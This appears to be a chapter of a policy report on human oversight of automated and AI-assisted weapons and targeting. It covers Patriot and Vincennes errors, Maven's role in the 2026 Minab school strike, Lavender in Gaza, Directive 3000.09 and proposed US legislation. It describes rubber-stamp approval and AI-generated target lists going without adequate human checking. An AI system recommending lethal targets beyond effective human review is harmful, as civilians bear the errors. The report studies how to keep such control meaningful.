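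### The Vincennes: right numbers, wrong reading

One possible lesson from Iraq is that software should only gather data and people should identify the targets. The USS *Vincennes*, a US Navy cruiser, used a similar division in 1988. Its Aegis combat system could track many aircraft at once and automate much of the firing process, but the crew still had to decide what type of aircraft the system was tracking.

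On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. It was flying towards them and did not answer their radio warnings. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide. Near the end of that time, his crew reported that the aircraft was descending, as if to attack. It was in fact climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when he fired. All 290 people on board died.

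The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that Aegis had collected accurate data. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported at the time that the admiral who led the investigation suspected stress and "unconscious distortion of data".

Another explanation for the altitude report is a mix-up of track numbers. Aegis gives each object a track number, and the airliner's was 4474. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the computer merged the airliner's track with another ship's and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet over the Gulf. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending, which was true of the jet.

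The display made this hard to notice because it had no indicator for whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Ding describes how Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, argued for such an indicator in the 1970s until he was "literally screaming" at his boss. Patriot's crews had a machine's conclusion and little means of checking it, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* had good data but had to do too much work to draw a conclusion from it. More automation, such as an arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing, might have helped the *Vincennes* crew.

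Such a display might not have saved the flight, though. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended considering one when he approved the investigation, but he doubted that the altitude report had been decisive. The report came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, and Rogers already had several other reasons to think he was under attack.

The captain of the nearby USS *Sides* watched the aircraft climb, saw no radar signals typical of an F-14, and correctly judged it to be an airliner. He didn't pass this on because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its better radar, could see more than he could.

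### Deciding beforehand

If nobody has time to review a shot, people can still decide in advance when to use automatic mode, which objects count as hostile, where the system may fire, and who can authorise it. They can take hours or weeks over these choices, consult maps and intelligence reports, and ask other people to look for mistakes.

Several such choices could have saved the Tornado. The Army could have narrowed the definition of an anti-radiation missile to fit what Iraq might use. Planners could have considered the batteries' positions when choosing the aircraft's route home. The Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft, and the British commander who reviewed the inquiry wanted every aircraft to test its IFF with a controller after take-off.

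A rule that allowed automatic fire only at objects on a ballistic path, and required approval for everything else, would have prevented automatic fire at the Tornado, which the software classified as a different kind of missile. It would not have saved White, because the ghost track looked like a ballistic missile. A corridor in which Patriot may not fire would protect friendly aircraft better against both errors, but an enemy who learns where it is can use it too. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs made the same point about the *Vincennes* when he said that an attacker might well choose a civilian air corridor if it confused the target.

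Limits also need to change when events show that they are wrong. The Army improved Patriot after 2003 by adding more oversight of firing decisions and teaching crews to question the software's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still not much longer and that similar mistakes still happened in tests when events didn't go as planned.

Designers set some of the most important limits. Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that 70 to 90% of the decisions affecting safety came at the concept stage. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in use, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. Patriot's crews could not add a decision point to automatic mode during a war. White died after their commanders tried to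 improvise one with the launchers.

### Drones in 2026

Drones have made the shortage of time worse because crews now face many targets as well as fast ones. Ukrainian forces destroyed nearly 57,400 Russian aerial targets in May 2026, according to a manufacturer's press release, sUAS News' *Ukrainian defence tech firm Yartura launches high-speed Dancer 4.5.0 interceptor* (2026). That is about 1,850 a day, or more than one a minute, spread across many crews. Missiles are too expensive to be the main defence against so many cheap drones, so companies are selling interceptor drones instead. Yartura's flies at up to 450 km/h and can manoeuvre by itself for another attack.

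A person may still decide to launch an interceptor like this and leave the last part of the chase to software. People disagree about how well the software works. Lange (2026), a commentator who says he tests such systems, writes that most demonstrations bring down few or no target drones, and that Ukraine still relies on thousands of human pilots and crews. This is only one person's opinion, but the more optimistic claims often come from companies that sell such systems.

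People now also set limits in advance for attack drones. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose what to bomb within an area people had marked on a map. The map limits where the drone may strike, but someone also has to make sure that nothing else in the area could be mistaken for a target.

Both kinds of mistake have done harm in the war with Iran. On 1 March 2026 a jet-powered Iranian Shahed drone got past the defences at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six US soldiers, according to Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026). *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) counts four US fighter jets lost to apparent friendly fire in the same war. Automation may have had no part in those four losses, since people also misidentify aircraft without it.

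Against small drones, a commander can limit automatic fire to objects too small to carry a person, which Patriot's crews could not do against missiles. A mistake is then more likely to destroy a friendly drone than to kill a friendly pilot. The limit works less well near an airport, where a stray interceptor could hit an airliner, or against a larger and faster drone like the one at Port Shuaiba, which is easier to mistake for a crewed aircraft on radar.

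## The Minab school strike and Maven: people approving targets at machine pace

Patriot crews had about a minute to decide because they thought a missile was coming at them, but people deciding whether to strike a building have much longer. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a US missile hit a two-storey primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A wall had separated the school from the naval base next door for about ten years. Software called the Maven Smart System helped choose targets for the campaign, but a person had to approve each strike.

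### From sensor to strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible targets with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. Google worked on it first but pulled out in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir took over. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Palantir turned Maven into a system that puts radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data on one screen. Since late 2024, Maven has also included Claude, Anthropic's language model, which can scan and summarise large numbers of documents.

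Maven and the military's staff divide the work roughly like this:

| Stage | Maven | People |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Combines data from sensors, reports and databases | Collect intelligence and keep the target database up to date |
| Analysing | Detects objects, summarises documents | Check what a site is and who uses it |
| Choosing | Suggests and ranks targets, gives coordinates, proposes a weapon and a unit | Lawyers review the target and a commander approves it |
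| Acting | Lets the commander order the strike from the same screen, then helps to assess the damage | A military unit carries out the strike |

The commander is usually a three-star general or admiral, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, which drew on interviews with more than a dozen people in March. Maven's role extends well into the choosing stage, where Onnasch and Wickens found that people become most likely to do badly when the automation is wrong.

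Maven's main attraction is its speed. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, says it could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards (GZERO Media, 2026). On the first day in Iran it suggested roughly 1,000 targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That averages one every 86 seconds. US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, and the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days.

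Two people familiar with the system told the Washington Post that this pace reduced Iran's ability to strike back. Speed helps a lot against a missile launcher, which may fire or drive away, and less against a building, although Iran could have moved whatever was inside.

The software does not shorten the time it takes to check a target. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare a site with recent images and public sources, a list of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working an eight-hour day. A list of 5,000 would take more than 300 people. The number of people who checked targets in February and the time they had for each are not public. They did not have to do all the checking on the day, though. The Israeli military says that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" on their lists before the war, and the site in Minab had probably been on the American one for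 years.

### How the school stayed on the list

The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, was once inside the perimeter of a base belonging to the naval branch of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International, cited by Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, show that a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post dates the wall to 2015 and the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. A play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a Semafor article.

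None of this reached the official target database. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs it, gives every site a number and assigns some part of the military to keep the entry current. For Minab, that was probably either the agency itself or the intelligence staff of Central Command, which directs US operations in the Middle East. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in data, and its automated replacement is years late.

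One analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. But that tool wasn't linked to the target database, which still listed the building as an Iranian naval facility. Staff later reviewed the building several times without changing the entry.

The New York Times reported that the images used for the target were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, three years after the school got its own entrances, and should have shown the wall. Old images therefore can't be the whole explanation. Someone also must have missed the changes to the site, perhaps because it was already listed as military and nobody compared the images with earlier ones.

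The base was what the military calls a deliberate target, one that planners choose in advance. According to Albergotti, such a target usually goes on a list that Central Command maintains and military lawyers examine, and reviewers look at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images. It isn't clear whether anyone did so in this case.

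US doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Central Command vetted the Minab target or who approved it. The reason for the strike is also uncertain. One Washington Post source said the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target, while another knew only of an arms depot on the target list in the same area.

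Several reviews are little better than one if every reviewer consults the same database. The Patriot command centre made a similar mistake in 2003 when it took a second radar's report as confirmation of the first. A reviewer needed a source outside the system to catch the error in Minab, such as the analyst's note, a new photograph or a web search.

The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10.45 a.m., an hour after the bombing of Iran began. The school was phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. Abdollah Karyanipak, a father who lost sons aged seven and eight, gave a later time. He said he arrived at about 11.20 and was waiting outside when the first missile hit. A representative of a media organisation with government ties attended his interview. Video from the scene appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school. The US Navy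 fires Tomahawks, and neither Iran nor Israel has any.

Counts of the dead vary. Iranian state media reported at least 175, and UN and Iranian officials at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12. A UN mission later reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Press reports in September put the toll at more than 150, including 123 children. By any of these counts, it was the deadliest reported strike of the war (Frankel, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, 2026).

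### Bad data, human error or too much trust in AI

Early explanations of the strike mostly pointed to human error rather than software. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and spoke of "human error in wartime". Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs, who had missed changes in the images and either overlooked the public information or left it out of the database. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it can take in far more material and a simple internet search would have found the school.

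He may be right about what AI could have done, but the military already had software that could compare images and read documents, and there is no sign that anyone had set it to check this site for a school. Even the first official findings did not rule out AI as a cause. Central Command's preliminary assessment, as Klare describes it, was that intelligence maps did not show the school and that the site had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

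In September, Bloomberg described an internal Pentagon inquiry that went further. According to a summary in Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), the inquiry blamed old intelligence, satellite images that nobody had updated in time, and too much trust in AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

A shortage of staff may have contributed. The Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, The Intercept (2026) reports, and officials said the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to protect civilians. People who check targets were already scarce before these cuts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

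Officials have consistently said that people make the final decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." David Petraeus, a retired general who once held the same post, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision about Minab.

All of these accounts can be true. The analyst's note went into the wrong system, so the database entry stayed wrong. Maven put the site forward with coordinates and a priority. The reviewers had too little time, too few colleagues or too much confidence in the list, and let it through. A commander then approved it. The officials' point is compatible with the inquiry's, because people can rely too much on a machine for a decision only if the decision is theirs to make.

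How much difference Maven made is still disputed. Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school, so the strike depended on the bad data. But it might have happened without Maven. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list, and planners with paper maps might have chosen it too. Still, Maven is a large part of why the campaign moved so fast, and a slower one would have given analysts more time to recheck the site.

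The number of targets also matters even if the software makes no mistakes of its own. Suppose one entry in 500 is badly out of date. A list of 1,000 targets would contain two such entries, and the 13,000 targets of the first 38 days would contain 26. To keep wrong strikes to two, reviewers would have to catch 24 of the 26 outdated entries while working much faster.

David Deptula, who planned much of the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the chain from finding a target to hitting it and AI that controls the chain. According to the officials, AI only supported it in Minab. Anthropic drew a similar line when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon barred the company for this and for refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have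 prevented the school strike, though, because a person approved it.

The Pentagon could settle much of this by releasing its records, which might show what the reviewers saw on their screens, how long they spent on the site and whether anyone looked beyond the database. Investigators began interviewing service members in March. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. CNN found that the Pentagon had also delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The inquiry's findings were still unpublished in late October. By September, the United States had not officially accepted responsibility, although Cooper had testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

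### Using Maven to check the list

Central Command responded to the strike by using more AI. Together with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, it made dozens of changes to the system, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also added more public information to its targeting process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

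This is a better use of the machine's speed than producing a longer target list. If Maven flagged 50 sites out of 1,000, analysts spending half an hour on each flagged site would need 25 hours, instead of 500 for the full list. A false alarm about a fixed building would also matter less than a correct one, since it would delay one strike, while a correct alarm might save a school.

The danger is in the other 950 sites, where automation bias may lead an analyst who sees no warning to assume that a check found nothing, when the system may only have lacked recent data. A tool that catches many errors could leave people less likely to find the rest, so its record on known civilian sites matters a great deal. Central Command could test the tool by adding a few hundred schools and clinics to a practice list, some of them with old military entries, and counting how many the system and its reviewers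 let through.

Maven also cannot correct the official database. If it detects that a barracks has become a school, an analyst still has to change the entry, or the false description will be there when someone next draws up a target list. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry about this. Shanahan had warned since Maven's early days that the biggest challenge was getting current, accurate data into the model. He also told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

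On 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives, held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The witnesses included staff of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. The Minab strike gives this view at least some support, because approval was part of the procedure and did not prevent the strike.

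### What people get wrong without AI

People made very similar mistakes before they had AI. In May 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that officers had used a flawed method to locate a Yugoslav military supply office, and that the databases meant to protect embassies still listed the Chinese embassy at its old address. Reviews of the target missed the mistake because they relied on those databases. Minab looks like the same error, made 27 years later with a much longer list of targets.

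Soldiers also misidentify buildings they can see. In October 2015 the crew of a US gunship in Kunduz, Afghanistan, was looking for a Taliban-held building but fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital a few hundred metres away, killing 42 people. The hospital was on a list of protected sites, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list. About a minute before firing, they sent the target's coordinates to their headquarters, where nobody realised in time that they matched the hospital's. A simple program that compared the two sets of coordinates might have caught the match in time.

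A single disaster doesn't show how often people are wrong. One of the few published comparisons of Maven with human analysts comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg obtained in 2024. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, as Air Force Times reports, and Maven's figure fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The system has changed a good deal since then. The test also measured object recognition, and even perfect recognition of buildings wouldn't show what people use them for.

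In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in helicopters to attack it. According to a survivor called Barakat, the men inside were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two of them died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people misidentified it. They might never have considered the vehicle without the detection.

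That account comes from *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. The investigation is mainly about Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven in December 2017. Civilian harm then increased, and Shabibi found no evidence that the software had reduced it. The Intercept's version is headlined *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, which readers could easily take to mean that AI caused the rise.

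Comparing civilian deaths before and after Maven arrived can't establish that. The number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so nobody outside the military can separate them from the rest. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the number of strikes then grew. Civilian deaths might have risen for those reasons alone, and without Maven they might have risen either more or less than they did. US forces in Somalia also made errors before Maven, including a September 2016 strike that killed up to 22 fighters from their own side.

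The analysis is still useful against the stronger claim, made by some advocates, that AI targeting protects civilians because it is more precise. If the effect were large, one might expect to see it in the casualty figures, but it doesn't appear there. A proper test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets, but only the Pentagon has the data to do that.

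### Lavender and the 20-second check

The most detailed allegations about hurried approval concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said it had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army gave officers wide permission to rely on Lavender after a check of several hundred cases suggested it was right about 90% of the time.

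One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the target was a man. At that rate, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. If 10% of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Because the armed groups had no female fighters, checking the target's sex would reveal an error when the system had marked a woman, but not when it had marked a man who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone.

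The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the conditions in international law and in the army's own directives.

The officers spoke anonymously, and six people can't describe the practice of a whole army, though Human Rights Watch (2026) has separately documented Israel's use of automated tools in war. The military's reply was mostly about what its rules required, while the officers described what they did under pressure, so both accounts could be partly accurate. But they contradict each other on whether officers treated the machine's output as a decision.

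Lavender also differs from the Minab case in what the machine contributed. The school was on the list because people had made a false record and failed to correct it, and a photograph could have exposed the mistake. Lavender's score was an inference from patterns in a person's data. To check it, a reviewer would need to investigate that person, which might take hours. The military has not published how long each officer spent on a name, which sources he opened or what share of names he rejected, all of which would help show whether anyone investigated.

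## Rules for weapons: "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not set a minimum time for reviewing a target or require a person to approve each shot, and it does not contain the phrase "human in the loop".

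### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if someone is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track, identify and rank possible targets and time the shot, as long as a person chooses what to attack.

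A "specific target group" means something like a particular formation of enemy tanks. The category of all tanks of a certain model does not count, so a weapon that searches for any tank of that model is autonomous.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will stop or request more input if it can't. They also check that the design accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target, that trained operators can understand the controls, and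 that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people
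- similar weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming

Patriot's automatic mode would probably fall under the exemption for defending bases. That exemption assumes that operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the crews in Iraq had very little time or information to decide whether to press the button. The definition depends on what the designers intended the operator to be able to do, so a weapon can meet it even if a tired crew could not step in.

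The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. The defence law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive to Congress, with the reason and expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

Exempt weapons still need testing in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts, and after software changes, testers must check that safety features still work. The directive's definition of failure includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, so the confusion over the launchers near Karbala would count. Minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", a term as open to interpretation as "appropriate", while still completing the mission. A rule that considered only the risk of firing would be hard to defend after the missed Scud at Dhahran.

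The directive binds only the Department of Defense. As Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out, it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to police and border forces. It also excludes cyber operations and any system that is not a weapon, so it may not cover software that only recommends targets, such as Maven.

### Two weapons, one phrase

The US government explained the word "appropriate" to other countries in a 2018 paper for talks in Geneva. It argued that no single level of human judgement suits every situation, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon.

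Suppose an officer fires a homing missile at a column of tanks nine kilometres away. She has chosen the column and checked what else is nearby. The missile flies for 30 seconds, switches on its seeker near the end and locks on to a tank by itself. Nobody can call it back. The directive relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the chosen tanks are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

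Another officer is on a ship under missile attack. He switches on a defensive gun that picks its own targets and fires at each in turn, while he watches and can stop it.

| | Homing missile | Ship's gun | Drone hunting any tank of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the target | Officer | Machine | Machine |
| Can a person stop it once it is active? | No | Yes, if there is time | Only while the radio link works |
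| Label in the directive | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous, supervised | Autonomous |
| Senior review | Exempt | Exempt | Required |

The officer with the missile is in the loop until launch and out of it afterwards, while the officer with the gun is on the loop throughout. Both arrangements can be "appropriate", although nobody can stop the missile after launch, despite its milder label.

The labels make more sense given how old the officer's information is when each weapon strikes. A tank moving at 40 km/h covers about 330 metres while the missile is in the air. A hunting drone might search for two hours, in which time the same tank could travel 80 kilometres and a farmer could drive a tractor into an area that was empty at launch. The officer's judgement about the column is still mostly valid when the missile arrives, but her judgement about a whole district may not be valid two hours later.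 It is therefore reasonable to require senior review for the drone and not for the missile.

The best defence of the flexible wording is that stricter rules would not suit every weapon. Requiring a person to approve each shot could make the ship's gun useless against a large salvo. Requiring that a person be able to stop any weapon after launch would ban the homing missile, even when the officer has checked the target carefully.

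It's hard to name an arrangement that the phrase would forbid. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for missing a chance to clear up the ambiguity, and the Arms Control Association noted that the Pentagon had again not explained the term. The department that wants a weapon also decides how much judgement is appropriate for it. Even people who welcomed the revision did not think it restricted much. According to Breaking Defense, the revision lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

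The Pentagon could keep the flexibility and still be more specific about each weapon. For the ship's gun, it could record how many seconds the officer is expected to have, what he will see on the screen, and which mistakes he should be able to catch. Testers could then check whether real crews catch them.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, fought over similar limits in a contract. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 9 January, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against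 the company in February and March.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence. Pentagon officials replied that the law already set the limits and that a private company should not dictate how the military operates.

Both had a point. A supplier knows a good deal about where its model fails, and an unreliable model endangers the soldiers using it as well as civilians. But a supplier is unelected and can't see most of the operations in which the military would use its model. If each supplier sets its own terms, the limits on American weapons will also depend on whose model the Pentagon buys.

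The weakness in the Pentagon's argument is that "lawful" rules out less than it may seem to. The law of war applies to every weapon, but no US statute bans fully autonomous ones. Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite, and President Donald Trump told it to do so on 5 June.

### The Senate's framework

Five days later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would put much of the directive into law, preventing the Pentagon from changing those parts by itself. Liang describes the draft as largely endorsing autonomous weapons and urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

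The draft keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) attributes that provision to Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona. The new phrase is no more precise than the old one, but the committee attached several requirements that an inspector could check.

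Systems would have to allow human supervision and include a way to intervene or stop them. Patriot met both conditions in 2003. A further requirement, that controllers get adequate monitoring data, might have helped more, because the officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" needed to know that the batteries would fire at once.

Systems would also need fail-safe mechanisms for switching to manual control. These help when software breaks down and there is time to take over, but much less against a large salvo or when the crew has lost the skill to work by hand. A separate section of the draft, proposed by Kelly and Senator Tom Cotton, partly addresses the problem of lost skills: the Pentagon would study how AI affects "essential warfighter skills".

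The requirement to keep records of target selection data and logic may be the most useful, because nobody can tell whether reviewers help without knowing what the machine recommended. After a strike like the one in Minab, records would also help investigators see whether a person had checked the target or only approved it.

A new repository would collect reports of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because there are usually more of them than disasters. Pilots over Iraq were taking evasive action to escape friendly Patriot radars, and a system that quickly collected reports of this might have warned commanders that something was wrong. The repository would work only if crews were willing to report their own mistakes.

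The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to make sure the weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds in its budget request for the year.

U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's stricter bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would make a named commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much AI contributed. This person would be the highest-ranking officer in command of the weapon, which would make it harder to blame a junior operator. But a senior officer can't personally judge thousands of drone attacks, so in practice she would mostly answer for the limits she set beforehand.

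Schiff's bill would also bar an uncrewed weapon that loses contact from selecting new targets. It could only continue against those a person had already chosen. This would protect people whom nobody had considered as targets. But an enemy could make the weapon less useful by jamming its radio link, and resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons to build autonomous drones.

The House version of the defence bill was much sparser, telling the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind but leaving it more of the details. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that negotiators had drawn from both versions. The bill was not yet law then. In that text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the sections on procurement and research include standards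 for autonomous defences against small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. None of their headings matches the Senate's framework, but negotiators did not necessarily drop it, since such rules could be elsewhere in the bill's nine divisions.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and an internal memo sets 1 October 2027 as the deadline for its first operations, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

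### Nuclear launch

The committee's draft leaves the level of human judgement open for most weapons, but it would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023.

The Biden administration had already promised, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should keep control of the decision to use them. This was a political understanding with no inspections, and no treaty commits every nuclear state to the same rule. The Soviet Union came closer than most to automation in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system for passing on a launch order if an attack had killed the leadership. By most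 accounts, even Perimeter left the last step to a few officers in a bunker.

A fixed rule suits the decision to use nuclear weapons better than it suits air defence. A country under drone attack may have to make thousands of decisions to fire in a day, and having a person approve each one slows its defence. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so human approval of each use would not create a backlog.

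The rarity of real attacks also makes false alarms more dangerous. Even warning software that mistakes something harmless for an attack on only one day in 10,000 would produce about one false alarm every 30 years. If the software could launch weapons by itself, that one mistake could start a nuclear war. Engineers could not estimate the error rate well, because they have no real nuclear attacks to test the software on.

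Something like this happened on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five, which the software did not take into account. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the alarm. The incident shows that a person can catch such an error, but not how often one would, since another officer might have trusted the screen.

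Waiting is also less dangerous when a country can still retaliate after an attack. Missiles on submarines at sea are hard to destroy, so a president doesn't have to launch them within minutes. The argument is weaker for missiles in fixed silos, which an attack might destroy on the ground. Rivals also have a good reason to want both sides to be slower to launch, since each is safer if a software error cannot launch the other's weapons. This differs from Baker's account of evenly matched rivals, in which each side has a reason to seek more speed.

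The Senate draft omits a ban on using AI to help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill on 2 June. Planners usually choose targets long before any launch, so they have time to check the software's suggestions. A ban would also be hard to define if the same programs analyse satellite images for many other purposes. These are plausible reasons for leaving targeting out, but they don't remove the risk. A president with a few minutes to decide would depend on warnings and options that other people, and possibly software, had prepared. The 2022 policy was broader in this respect because it covered actions critical to *informing* the decision.

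### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control" to the American wording. In an influential philosophical account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control. Neither requires a person to fire the weapon directly, although the phrase may suggest it.

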